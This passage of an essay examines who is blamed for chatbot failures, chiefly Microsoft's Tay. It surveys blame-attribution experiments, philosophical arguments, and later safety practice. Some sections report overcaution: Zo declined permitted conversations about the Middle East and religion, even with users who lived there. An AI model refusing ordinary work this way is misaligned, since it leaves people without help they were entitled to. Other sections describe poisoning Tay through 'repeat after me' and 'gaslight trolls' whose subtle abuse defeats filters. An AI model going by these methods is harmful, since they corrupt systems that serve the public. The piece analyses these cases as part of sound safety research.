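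When George had acted on purpose, participants rated blame on a scale from 1 to 7 at 6.13 for the developers, 5.33 for the company that employed Lucy, and 4.35 for George. When he had malfunctioned, George's rating fell to 2.93, but the developers' was still 5.94. The order was the same in two further experiments, with 186 and 151 participants, in which George only cut Lucy's finger or cost the company a fifth of its quarterly profit. The story mentioned no mistake by the developers. Participants seem to have assumed that a robot that kills someone must have been badly made, which is roughly how Caroline Sinders reasoned about Tay.

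Participants in Sullivan and Fosso Wamba's study could not blame Lucy, a woman crushed by a robot, because she was not one of the answers offered. The researchers classed users as victims, and they relied on a theory that people do not see a victim as a culprit in the same event. That assumption is reasonable in Lucy's case, but it would be risky for chatbots, because OpenAI has cited misuse by a user who died.

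### Whether the AI takes blame away from the company

A company might hope that people will blame it less if they blame its chatbot more, and an early experiment seems to support this. *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations* (Shank and DeSanti, 2018) used seven incidents from the news, such as an AI beauty contest judge that chose mostly light-skinned winners. Some participants read a version in which the violation happened, and others read a version in which it did not. Reading about a violation made people rate the AI's conduct as more wrong, but made no such difference to their ratings of the organisation, the programmer or the users.

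However, this finding is about changes in ratings between the two versions, and it does not mean that participants thought the AI had behaved worse than the organisation. People who already disapproved of a company for letting a machine judge beauty could have rated it just as harshly in both versions. Only 43.5% of the participants who read about a violation said they were sure that a moral violation had occurred.

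Shank and DeSanti also found that people who attributed more of a mind to the AI thought it had acted more wrongly. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), Joo tested whether this reduces the blame placed on the company. In the first of three studies, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, including one in which software labels photographs of Black people as gorillas. They rated the AI's ability to plan, intend and feel, then divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government.

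For each extra point participants gave the AI on a seven-point scale of how much mind it had, they assigned it about 3.8 percentage points more of the responsibility and the company about 3 fewer. The shares of the programmer and the government did not fall significantly. The link between perceived mind and blame for the AI was strongest in a story about an AI that expressed contempt for disabled people, which resembles the Lee Luda case. But Joo found only a correlation, and people who like to blame machines might describe them as having minds for that reason.

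In the second study, Joo varied how human the AI seemed. Some of the 163 participants read about an unnamed program that decided who got vaccines first, and others read about "Tay", described as a tall man of 30 with a dog and a fondness for *Star Wars*. Joo invented this Tay, which has no connection with Microsoft's chatbot. Participants who read the human description blamed the AI about two-thirds of a point more on a seven-point scale. They did not blame the company less. If anything, they blamed the other parties slightly more, but the difference was not significant.

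In the third study, participants again divided 100% of the responsibility among the parties. All 101 read about an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old, but for some of them the AI was named Tony and played the guitar. Tony got a larger share of the responsibility than the unnamed AI, and his company got a smaller share than the unnamed AI's company. Both differences only just reached the usual threshold for significance, and only because Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Neither would have been significant under the more common two-tailed test. The one-tailed test is also hard to justify for the company, because Joo had not predicted which of the human parties would get less of the responsibility.

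The experiments therefore give fair support to the claim that people blame an AI more when it seems human, but much weaker support to the claim that the company benefits. Joo found that benefit only when the shares of blame had to add up to 100%, so any increase in the AI's share had to reduce someone else's. It may still be meaningful that the company's share fell rather than the programmer's.

Other researchers also found no sign of a trade-off when people could blame each party as much as they liked. In Sullivan and Fosso Wamba's story of Lucy's death, blame for the robot was almost unrelated to blame for the company or the developers, and in their story about lost profits, blame for all three rose together. Lima and colleagues found that participants who thought the machine was at fault blamed its developer slightly more than other participants did.

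Designers give chatbots names and hobbies to make them appealing. Microsoft gave Tay an age, a sex and a way of talking, and journalists later described it as an innocent victim. Judging by Joo's studies, such a persona probably makes people more willing to hold the chatbot responsible. But it is doubtful that this helps the company much, because participants throughout the studies blamed the AI less than the humans, however human it seemed.

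### How the question affects the answer

The disagreement over who gets the most blame is mostly a result of how the researchers asked.

| Study | Parties on offer | Scale | Who got the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and Lagnado, no developer | User, AI | Separate ratings | The AI, unless the user ordered the crime |
| Carro and Lagnado, with developer | User, AI, developer | Separate ratings | The developer, unless the user ordered the crime |
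| Sullivan and Fosso Wamba | AI, company, developers | Separate ratings | The developers |
| Lima and colleagues | AI, developer, organisation using the AI | Separate ratings | Usually the organisation |
| Joo, first and third studies | AI and several human parties | Shares of 100% | Humans, ahead of the AI |

Participants blame the AI most only when the sole alternative is a user who asked for something harmless. When they can also choose a developer or a company, they blame it more than the AI. An opinion poll that asked whether users or the chatbot were to blame for an offensive remark would not show this.

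Lima and colleagues apply the word "user" to a firm or hospital that adopts somebody else's AI and uses it on the public, not to a person who talks to it. Chai, which built its companion app on a free model, was in much the same position. The study found heavy blame for users in this sense. The hospital's blame score was 5.16 out of 6 when the patient died and 4.40 when she was treated, although it had made the same decision in both cases. A discriminatory explanation, such as ranking a patient as less urgent because she was a woman, mainly raised blame for the developer.

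How people judge each party depends on the wording of the question, even when the parties stay the same. In Carro and Lagnado's story of the ordered crime, Brown scored highest for blame and the developer scored highest for foresight. Lima and colleagues asked both how much blame each party deserved and how responsible it had been for making sure that the decision was correct. In the job applicant's case, participants rated this responsibility at 2.66 out of 6 for the AI, 4.10 for the developer and 4.03 for the hiring firm. Some people who blame a machine for a bad decision evidently still think that preventing the decision was someone else's job.

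Averages can also hide disagreement about whether it makes sense to blame a machine. Lima and colleagues could classify 993 explanations. In 174 of these, the writers rejected the idea of blaming a machine, and they gave the AI almost no blame. In another 417, the writers pointed to the AI's part in the decision, and they blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans. The overall average for the AI, around 3 out of 6, describes neither group well.

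For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 regular chatbot users, all under 30, about 11 kinds of manipulative reply, such as flattery, hidden advertising and false claims to be a doctor or counsellor. Asked an open question about who was responsible, participants named companies and developers, the model itself, and users, even though no user had asked for manipulation. They often said that responsibility was shared or unclear. Some participants objected that users could do little about the manipulation, and one said of a political bias that users can't avoid what they don't notice.

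Only 17 of the 34 participants recognised excessive flattery as manipulative. One read a reply that praised a person for giving up their medication and found it "heart-warming", then felt deceived after seeing a more responsible answer. Even when people recognised the manipulation, they preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of 310 cases. This is a problem for any survey about a failure like ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, because people who enjoyed the flattery may not think anyone is to blame.

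### Jurors and newspaper readers

Carro and Lagnado argue that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, so experiments on ordinary people's intuitions can help explain them. But their vignettes begin with "Investigations confirmed" and then state what each party did and why, which the two sides in a trial usually dispute. Jurors hear rival accounts, often for days, receive instructions on the law and have to discuss the case with each other, none of which was part of these experiments.

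In one respect, Joo's shares of 100% are closer to a jury's task than the free ratings are, because jurors in negligence cases in many American states divide fault between the parties by percentage. But a chatbot can't be a party. Jurors who would have given Tony a fifth of the responsibility would have to give it to somebody else, and nobody has tested who would get it.

Newspaper readers are more like the participants, since they also read a short account written by someone else. But they chose the story and know the company, whereas most of the companies in the vignettes are invented. Opinions may also have changed since the older experiments. Joo collected the data in January and February 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, when far fewer people had talked to a chatbot that could hold a convincing conversation.

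The vignettes are least informative about the deaths. Carro and Lagnado open their paper with two teenagers who killed themselves after long relationships with chatbots, but their experiments are about Henry Brown, a user who wanted money, and a bank that lost it. In the lawsuits the user is also the victim, so ratings of Brown give little idea of how people would judge a user who died.

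## Philosophical arguments about who is responsible

Philosophers ask whom people ought to blame, which may differ from whom they do blame in experiments. Some have argued that sometimes nobody is to blame when a learning machine does harm.

### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument of this kind, Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from ordinary objects such as candles, where whoever has control is responsible. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

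Learning machines complicate the usual ways of assigning responsibility. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic patterns in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great expense. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The lift may not even be defective, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

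1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and control requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that keeps learning after release takes its behaviour partly from its surroundings and its users, so its designer cannot predict what it will do in a given case.
3. The people who operate it cannot predict this either.
4. So for some of the harm such machines do, nobody is responsible.

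Going by the technical record, Tay is a much worse example of a responsibility gap than Microsoft's advertising implied. A chatbot that learned its behavior from strangers, as Tay was supposed to, would be a near-perfect example. But the "repeat after me" function did the same thing every time, so the user controlled the words and Microsoft controlled the function, which left no gap in responsibility. The reply about Ricky Gervais is a better candidate, because probably nobody could have predicted it. But if Smerity was right that such replies were near-copies of old text, they came from material that Microsoft had chosen and could have searched.

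Matthias also concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning of the dangers, even if it was not responsible for the executive's wait. Similarly, a drunk driver has little control over his car when it leaves the road, but he is to blame because he decided to drive. By the same reasoning, Microsoft could be to blame for releasing Tay even if it had not foreseen any of the tweets.

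Matthias answers that the decision to use learning machines is not a fault, because society cannot do without them. Simpler machines cannot explore planets, control traffic or diagnose illness. That is plausible for his example of a cancer-detecting program in a rural area with no pathologist. It does not help Microsoft, because nobody needed Tay, which one of the company's own researchers described as entertainment.

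### The burden of care

In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) agree with Matthias that designers cannot predict what learning software will do, but they draw almost the opposite conclusion.

1. Nobody can predict in detail how software that learns from the public will behave.
2. Its designers know this, or ought to.
3. Anyone who knowingly exposes the public to unpredictable behaviour has a duty to limit the possible damage beforehand.
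4. So designers of learning software owe the public more care than other designers do, and cannot plead ignorance when it misbehaves.

Miller and colleagues argue that designers of learning software have an additional burden of care. Such software keeps changing after release, and its designers may not know which part of it produced a given remark, whereas a company can usually trace a reported error in ordinary software to the code and fix it. Adapting the maxim about ignorance of the law, they write that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". They consider it reckless to release a learning program without a clear sense of how it might develop.

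Some precautions, such as having people check a chatbot's output, work even against dangers that nobody has listed. This is one reply to the objection that Microsoft could expect something to go wrong without knowing what to prevent. Another is that Microsoft had more than a general warning, since researchers had known for 15 years that people abuse chatbots.

Miller and colleagues argue that the burden required, at minimum, human monitoring during Tay's first 24 hours. They say the public would then have seen none of the offensive tweets. Without visible results, the trolls would not have known whether they had succeeded. This is true only if staff approved each tweet before Tay posted it, because an employee watching the account would see an offensive tweet at the same time as the public. Tay posted about 100 tweets a minute. At five seconds per tweet, eight or nine people would have had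 to read continuously, with others to relieve them. Microsoft could have afforded that, although Tay would have answered more slowly. Alternatively, it could have let in fewer users.

They also wanted a controlled setting and participants who had agreed to take part. Microsoft called Tay an experiment, but a university proposing the same experiment would have had to submit it to a review board, and they thought the board would probably have objected. They wanted similar boards for all learning software that deals with the public. Designers would need to tell a board what they did and did not know about their system. They asked for more testing and filtering, and a longer wait before release.

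They point to Candid, a social media app that used machine-learning software to judge people's posts instead of writing its own, as a more responsible way to study conversation. Candid could wrongly reject one person's post, but it did not expose the public to text written by a machine.

Under these demands, Microsoft would have had to give up much of what it wanted from Tay, which was contact with a very large crowd. That seems acceptable for a toy, but it would be harder to justify for a program that could save lives, because delay also does harm.

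Miller and colleagues assume throughout that Tay was learning from its users, which nobody outside Microsoft has confirmed. If it was not, the case against the company becomes simpler. Testers should have caught a function that posted whatever a stranger typed, and that argument needs no special theory of learning software.

### Many hands

Both arguments treat the designer as one person. In a 1996 essay that Cooper and colleagues revisit, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum pointed out that many people usually contribute to a complicated computer system, and that the one whose action comes just before the harm is often not the one who made the important decisions. So it can be very hard to say who is to blame, and often nobody accepts responsibility. Nissenbaum calls this the problem of "many hands". Unlike Matthias, who concludes that nobody is responsible, she thinks the responsible people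 exist but are difficult to find.

The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and a weak response to accident reports as contributing factors. Any one of these lapses alone might not have killed anyone.

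Tay was also the work of many hands. Two Microsoft teams, Fuse Labs and Bing, built it on technology from XiaoIce, and improvisational comedians supplied some of its witty replies. Somebody wrote the captions it put on photographs, somebody else may have decided that it would accept any photograph, and an executive presumably approved releasing it on Twitter. Each of them could have done their part without foreseeing that Tay would caption a photograph of Hitler.

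The number of people who contributed to Tay is a weak excuse for Microsoft, which employed most of them. Cooper and colleagues argue that tracing harm through a chain of contributors is a solvable technical problem. Microsoft knew who had worked on Tay and presumably had its logs. Outsiders cannot name the person who kept the repeat function because Microsoft has not told them, and the number of people involved has little to do with it.

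Nissenbaum also described how calling every error a "bug" makes it harder to hold anyone to account, because it treats errors as natural hazards, like hail. Sinders rejected this excuse for Tay, writing that its racism and harassment were features because Microsoft had put them in public-facing software. Peter Lee's word "vulnerability" has a similar effect, since it suggests a weakness that attackers found and leaves out who left it there.

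People also have a habit of blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helped cause the injury but had no intent, and people who accept it as the explanation tend to stop looking for a person responsible.

### Symbiotic agency

Neff and Nagy attribute the action more widely still, including to the users and the machine. They start from the psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of proxy agency, which means getting somebody else to act for you when you cannot do something yourself or expect them to do it better. People can use machines this way too. But a chatbot also shapes what its users can do, and it can do very little without them. Neff and Nagy therefore infer that Tay's tweets resulted from "multiple intersecting agencies". They call the relationship symbiotic agency, after the biological term for species that depend on each other.

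A user who dictated a slogan to Tay fits this description well. He acted through Tay, and got an audience and a joke that he could not have had by posting it under his own name. His idea of Tay as something to break also mattered as much as Microsoft's idea of it as a companion for young adults.

This is persuasive as an account of causes, but it does not settle who was at fault. Neff and Nagy ask whether the blame should lie with Tay, its coders, the executives who commissioned it, all Twitter users or a few pranksters, and they do not choose. But they object to blaming the users alone, a view they connect with a common belief that technology goes wrong only when some human behaves immorally.

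Spreading responsibility this far may leave nobody to answer for anything. A network of intersecting agencies cannot apologise to Zoë Quinn or repair a filter. The members of 4chan were anonymous, and most were never going to come forward. Microsoft would have an even better excuse than the coordinated attack if it could say that it was only one part of a symbiosis.

Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues argue that everyone shares responsibility for Tay but only Microsoft is accountable. This position combines two philosophical approaches, one that locates responsibility in a bot's whole environment and another that locates it in the people and institutions that shape the bot. They reason, roughly, that Tay could not tell right from wrong, so its designers should have planned for that, and that the designers are also the ones who can prevent a repeat.

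Holding only the designer answerable solves the practical problem, because Microsoft had the code, the records and the off switch, so it could answer questions that no troll could. But it seems more accurate to say that the designer always has to answer for the chatbot, and other people have to answer for what they did with it. A person who typed a slogan can explain that choice better than Microsoft can, and it would have been fair to make Twitter explain how it dealt with harassment.

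### Whether the trolls were a moral crumple zone

Perhaps the trolls took blame that belonged to Microsoft. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they believed too much water was flowing, when the reactor was losing it. Their control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the plant's managers had ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error.

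Elish argues that blame ought to match control, which designers and managers of an automated system share with its operator. After a well-publicised accident, however, attention goes to the nearest human being, who therefore gets more blame than their share of control would justify.

Tay failed under the conditions Elish describes, with heavy publicity and a press that often treated the technology as innocent. The people in a crumple zone don't have to be employees. Other drivers often ran into the back of Google's experimental self-driving cars, and Google nearly always blamed humans in its accident reports. Elish suggests that the cars may have driven in ways the drivers behind them did not expect.

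Even so, trolls are a poor match for the operators at Three Mile Island, who were trying to prevent an accident and had bad information. A user who typed a slogan after "repeat after me" wanted the result, chose every word of it, and knew roughly what would happen. People who blame him for that tweet are right that he had control over it.

Elish's idea fits better when people blame users for everything Tay said. The person who asked Tay whether Ricky Gervais was an atheist and the man who asked Bing's chatbot about cinema times had no control over the answers. A headline that blames "Twitter" for Tay groups the first of these users with the trolls. The trolls may also have been blamed for replies they had nothing to do with. Elish says the operators' actions made the accident worse, so the idea can also apply to people who deserve some blame but receive too much.

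An essay on AIhub adds that people in a crumple zone also do the corrective work that prevents most failures, and that the machine gets the credit for this work. If Microsoft's staff did rewrite Tay's answers about Gamergate during the day, they were doing this kind of work.

### How user and designer can both be fully at fault

Trolls deserve more blame than some of Microsoft's critics gave them. These critics wrote about trolls almost as if they were bad weather, which a competent designer plans for and nobody condemns.

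1. A person who knowingly does wrong, and could easily have refrained, is to blame for it.
2. The people who dictated racist slogans to Tay knew what the words meant, and nobody made them do it.
3. A weak safeguard makes a wrong easier to commit, but it does not force or trick anyone into committing it.
4. So these users were to blame, however careless Microsoft had been.

A chatbot's weak safeguards do not excuse the users who abuse it, just as an unlocked door does not excuse a burglar. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues argue that hate speech is serious enough that users must answer for their messages whatever their purpose, even if they were only playing with a machine and meant no harm. That goes a little far, since purpose usually affects how much blame a person deserves. Someone who tests a filter in a private chat has done less wrong than someone who aims a slur at a named woman. But joking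 is a poor defence for someone who typed a slogan knowing that others would read it on a public account.

The users' guilt does not make Microsoft less guilty. If blame requires causing harm through a faulty action, each party has to be judged separately, and more than one can be to blame. One user failed to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark and then turned to "repeat after me". The harm required both his actions and Microsoft's, but each was at fault independently of the other. His intentions were just as bad before Tay's defences failed as they were afterwards. Microsoft had been careless before he arrived, and this would have been true even if every user that day had been polite.

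A common objection is that a deliberate wrong shifts the blame to the wrongdoer from whoever merely made it possible. This is often right, but not when guarding against the wrongdoer was part of the job. A shop that sells a kitchen knife is not to blame for a stabbing it had no reason to expect. But a night watchman who sleeps through a burglary cannot defend himself by saying that the burglar was a criminal. A company that lets strangers put words on its public account is much more like the watchman than the shop.

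The trolls and Microsoft can both be fully at fault without being equally bad. Malice usually deserves a harsher judgment than carelessness, but each troll was responsible for a handful of Tay's tweets, while Microsoft's decisions affected all 96,000.

### Treating Tay as a speaker

Tay's tweets were closer to a parrot's phrases than to opinions, though many people who argued about Tay thought it meant them. A speaker has to understand a statement to mean it, and Tay only retrieved and recombined text, so it did not believe its tweet that Hitler was right. This is a safe claim about Tay, but people dispute how far it holds for the much more capable chatbots of 2026.

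Quinn reasonably objected to Tay's insult, because words can hurt even when no speaker means them. But blaming Tay achieves nothing, because the program could not feel guilty, make amends or decide to behave better.

Microsoft's design encouraged people to treat Tay as a person. Tay's profile identified it as a bot, but Miller and colleagues point out that users had to make an effort to find that text, while a picture of a young woman appeared beside every tweet. They call this an implicit deception and think designers should have to justify any deception case by case. Even Neff and Nagy call Tay "she", following Microsoft's usage.

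People may think a program that seems human has intentions, and then hold it responsible instead of the company that made it. Cooper and colleagues have a similar worry about calling software "intelligent" or demanding "accountable algorithms", because both phrases assign a moral duty to something that cannot have one. The experiments on named and unnamed AIs only weakly supported the idea that companies escape blame this way. If anyone did excuse Microsoft because Tay seemed like a person, they should instead have counted that against the company, which had chosen to make Tay seem like one.

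## How company safety practice changed

After a chatbot failed, companies had to decide what to do differently before the next release. A company that thinks users attacked its chatbot will look for ways to keep attackers out, while one that blames its own design will change the chatbot. Companies also had reasons besides Tay to make chatbots safer, and might have introduced many of the safeguards that appeared after March 2016 anyway. Papers, manuals and policies that name an earlier failure are better evidence of its influence than timing alone, although some mention it only as an illustration.

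### Tay in the security manuals

Security researchers soon began citing Tay as an example of data poisoning, probably because it was a famous case outside a laboratory. Earlier work had shown, for example, that an attacker could corrupt a spam filter by feeding it misleading emails. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on learning systems, cited Tay to show that poisoning was more than "an academic exercise in vitro". *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020) described a collective effort to exploit how Tay learned from conversations. Both papers assumed that Tay had learned its worst remarks from trolls.

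Microsoft's own staff also classified Tay as the victim of an attack. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) divided failures into intentional ones, in which an adversary tries to subvert a system, and unintentional ones, in which a system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome" without anyone attacking it. It listed eleven kinds of intentional failure and six unintentional kinds, and gave Tay as an example of poisoning, which is intentional.

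They also considered whether the attacker in each kind of attack was misusing the system in a technical sense. For poisoning, they wrote that "it feels like the attacker is not misusing the system". Tay's trolls needed only a Twitter account and messaged Tay the same way everyone else did. Peter Lee, by contrast, described them as people who "exploited a vulnerability".

Tay would also fit at least two of the unintentional failures. One is distributional shift, in which a system tested in one environment cannot cope with another, as may have happened when Microsoft took XiaoIce's technology from China to Twitter. Another is incomplete testing, the failure to test a system in the conditions it will meet. A failure can involve both an attack and poor testing, but an engineer who looked up Tay under poisoning would learn only about the attack.

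Siva Kumar and colleagues report that Microsoft used their classification to change how the whole company develops software. Before releasing a learning system, engineers now had to work out how someone might attack it, and security staff got a standard way of rating the weaknesses they found. Tay's own influence on these changes is harder to establish, because the classification also drew on a rapidly growing research literature, which included more than 200 papers on attacks from the previous two years.

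The following year, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, reported what other organisations were afraid of. The researchers, all from Microsoft, interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, among them banks, healthcare organisations and government bodies. They went through a list of eleven attacks and asked which would do the most damage. Ten organisations chose poisoning and six chose theft of their model. (The published answers add up to 29, so there is a small mistake somewhere.)

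The researchers thought poisoning had caught companies' attention "perhaps because of the cultural significance of Tay". In one interview that supports this guess, a financial technology firm that used machine learning to suggest products to customers said it worried about an "inappropriate recommendation like attack on Tay". This is good evidence that Tay influenced that firm's fears, but it doesn't tell us much about the other nine that chose poisoning.

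The organisations had not yet done much about their fears. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools, and only six of the 28 in the study were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" compared with ordinary phishing emails. The study covered only failures caused by malicious attackers, so it cannot show whether these organisations were more worried about their own design mistakes.

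Siva Kumar and colleagues asked for a public catalogue of attacks on learning systems, preferably as an extension of MITRE's widely used catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, and Microsoft released such a catalogue later in 2020 with several partners, including IBM and Nvidia, according to Yee Wei Law of the University of South Australia. They renamed it ATLAS in 2021. It has had an entry on Tay since October 2020, which lists Microsoft as the organisation that reported the case.

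MITRE calls the entry "Tay Poisoning" and names "4chan Users" as the attackers. In its account, they reached Tay through Twitter and found that it used their conversations as training data. They used "repeat after me" to fill that data with racist language, which Tay then repeated to innocent users without prompting.

Nobody outside Microsoft has shown that the last step happened, and MITRE gives no example of it. The entry cites Lee's blog post, a magazine article and two databases of AI failures. Microsoft may have given MITRE unpublished information, but the entry contains no sign of it.

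This may hardly matter to security engineers, since somebody could poison a learning chatbot this way and the entry serves as a reminder to prevent it. It matters more for the argument over blame, because the catalogue has a space for the attacker and a space for the target, so Microsoft appears as the victim and the witness. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* defines the technique as planting weaknesses that may be hard to detect and that the attacker can use later. That definition overstates the sophistication of people who wanted to make a chatbot praise Hitler and post the screenshot.

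### Learning from helpers and ignoring trolls

One simple way to protect a learning chatbot is to have a person check what it learns. Mind Matters (2018) quotes Lauren Kunze, chief executive of the chatbot company Pandorabots, as saying that its bots could remember details within a conversation, but a human supervisor had to approve anything they kept for use with other people. She also said that trolls from 4chan had organised several attempts to corrupt the company's chatbot Mitsuku, all of which failed.

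Checking by hand takes a lot of work when a chatbot has a very large audience. Meta released BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022, and planned to train later versions on their conversations and feedback. The same month, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proposed ways to automatically separate the "helpers" among such users from the "trolls". It cited Miller and colleagues' article on Tay as evidence that people deliberately teach chatbots bad behaviour. This is consistent with Miller and colleagues mainly blaming Microsoft, because a designer who accepts a burden of care has to do something about trolls.

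Ju and colleagues tested their methods on a classifier, a program that sorts messages into safe and unsafe, rather than on a chatbot. In each test, the classifier learned from about 200 messages, which the researchers divided among invented users, roughly ten each. In the standard test, half of the users were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, and the rest were helpers, who labelled their messages correctly.

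One of the methods combines a judgment of the message with a judgment of the person who sent it:

1. Divide the labelled messages into groups. For each group, train a model on the other groups, so that no model judges a message it has learned from.
2. Have the model estimate p, the probability that a message is unsafe. The message's trust score, f, is the probability the model gives to the label the user chose. This is p if the user called the message unsafe and 1 − p if the user called it safe.
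3. Average the trust scores of the same user's other messages. Call this average g.
4. Calculate the final score as αf + (1 − α)g. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the message counts compared with the user's record.
5. Remove every message that scores below a chosen threshold, and train the classifier on the rest.

Suppose a passenger on the railway's chatbot labels "People from Eastbridge are thieves" as safe, and the model gives it a 60% chance of being unsafe. The trust score is then 0.4. If α is 0.5 and the passenger's other messages average 0.9, the final score is 0.65. A prankster who gives the sentence the same label, but whose other messages average 0.2, gets 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the method discards the prankster's label and keeps the passenger's, even though both are wrong.

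A blunter method did better in most tests. It discards everything from users whose labels disagree with the model too often, then discards any remaining message whose label disagrees with the model. The table shows the finished classifier's error rate, which would be 50% for guessing.

| Users in the training data | No filtering | Judging messages only | Combined score | Removing users, then messages | All troll data removed |
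|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% | 5% | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Half are trolls who reverse most labels | 31% | 19% | 15% | 12% | 8% |
| Half are trolls who call everything safe | 21% | 20% | 17% | 10% | 6% |
| Half are trolls who send only subtle abuse and call it safe | 21% | 31% | 30% | 28% | 5% |

The best method cut the error rate from 31% to 12% against ordinary trolls. Trolls usually misbehave more than once, so a user's message history is better evidence of trolling than any single message. The method removed 83% of the troll examples, but it also discarded a lot of useful material, since 46% of the examples it removed were not troll examples.

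None of Ju and colleagues' methods did better than no filtering against the users in the last row, whom they call "gaslight trolls". The training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such subtle abuse, so the model probably had trouble recognising it. Ju and colleagues thought this kind of attack was realistic, and a patient troll could presumably learn to do it.

The researchers also used conversations from BlenderBot 3. In one sample, paid reviewers judged 31% of people's messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those, or about 13% of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate. In a test on 527 messages from 81 conversations, considering the user's record again identified bad messages better than judging each message alone. The researchers tested only detection, not whether a chatbot trained on the filtered conversations would behave better or whether mistakes would build up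 over repeated rounds of learning.

Filtering what users teach a chatbot guards against the failure Tay is famous for, but it does not stop users from dictating what the chatbot says. It also could not have prevented BlenderBot 3's own scandal, in which the chatbot repeated antisemitic claims from its original training data or the web.

### Zo and the subjects it would not discuss

Microsoft changed its approach with Zo, its next English-language chatbot. It launched Zo in December 2016 on a single messaging app, Kik, and Fortune (2016) found it unclear why the company had chosen only one. Entrepreneur attributed the choice to Tay's public failure on Twitter, which is a reasonable guess, but the explanation was the magazine's rather than Microsoft's. BloombergQuint reported the other obvious difference from Tay in its headline, *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*.

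Blocking a subject works whether or not the user means harm, so Microsoft did not have to identify trolls. But in 2017, Zo still called the Quran violent and gave BuzzFeed News an opinion on the capture of Osama bin Laden. Microsoft said it had taken action to stop such replies. According to Entrepreneur, Microsoft did not claim this time that users had tried to corrupt the chatbot.

Zo also refused conversations it should have had. A Quartz reporter checked on Zo for more than a year for *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*. The Hustle's *Why, though?* summarises one of her complaints, that Zo would not discuss the Middle East even with users who said they lived there. Quartz's headline exaggerates, because a chatbot that changes the subject does less harm than one that praises Hitler, but Zo would treat a user who mentioned living in Beirut the same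 way as a troll.

*Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) attributes chatbots' poor handling of conversations about race to biased databases, software that focuses more on the form of a sentence than its meaning, and learning algorithms whose workings are hard to inspect. Designers commonly rely on a blacklist of words to filter out, according to a discussion of the work in The Society Pages. A blacklist cannot distinguish an insult aimed at Muslims from a Muslim describing her weekend. Schlesinger and colleagues wanted chatbots that could talk about race competently instead of avoiding it. Their argument covers chatbots in general, but it fits Microsoft's Zo well, and one of the three worked at Microsoft Research.

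Microsoft withdrew Zo from one service after another in 2019, according to Wikipedia's *Zo (bot)*.

### Attacking a chatbot in order to improve it

Researchers at Facebook, as Meta was then called, tried to replace word lists with classifiers that could recognise an offensive sentence even if every word in it was harmless. For *Build it Break it Fix it* (2019), they trained a classifier and paid people to write offensive messages that it would classify as safe. They then retrained it on the messages that got through, many of which contained no swearing, and repeated the process.

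The abstract cites Miller and colleagues' article on Tay as a reason to guard chatbots against offensive behaviour by humans. The researchers thus started from the view that users were the problem and responded by improving the system. In practice, blaming users and blaming designers often led to the same work.

*Recipes for Safety* (2020) extended the approach to what the chatbot itself said. Paid workers tried to get a chatbot to say something unsafe, and the researchers compared several remedies. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) report in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* that the most successful was a classifier that checked both the user's message and the chatbot's reply, with the chatbot giving a prepared answer if either was offensive. A check like this would probably have stopped many of the slogans that users dictated to Tay, because it would have applied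 to the chatbot's words no matter who composed them.

The other remedies included blocking listed words and removing offensive text from the training data. Cleaning the data helps, but Dinan and colleagues cited research in which chatbots trained on clean data still sometimes answered abuse with "counter-aggression". They considered it too simple to look for causes only in the data, since designers also choose the model and decide how to judge it. Designers usually judged chatbots by how engaging or human they seemed, neither of which measures harm.

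*Recipes for Safety* also had its chatbot avoid a list of sensitive subjects, including politics, religion, drugs and medical advice. Dinan and colleagues admit that the list was "somewhat arbitrarily selected". Its first two subjects are the ones Microsoft had blocked in Zo. A classifier that processes whole sentences should make fewer absurd refusals than a word list. But if the designer has decided that the chatbot will not discuss religion, a Muslim user still can't talk to it about her faith.

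Dinan and colleagues named two of their three kinds of unsafe behaviour after earlier chatbots.

| Name | What the chatbot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instigator (Tay) effect | Produces harmful content | Tay wrote that it hated feminists |
| Yea-sayer (ELIZA) effect | Agrees with a harmful remark or responds to it badly | Zo, told that women exaggerate their problems at work, answered "Heck women:(" |
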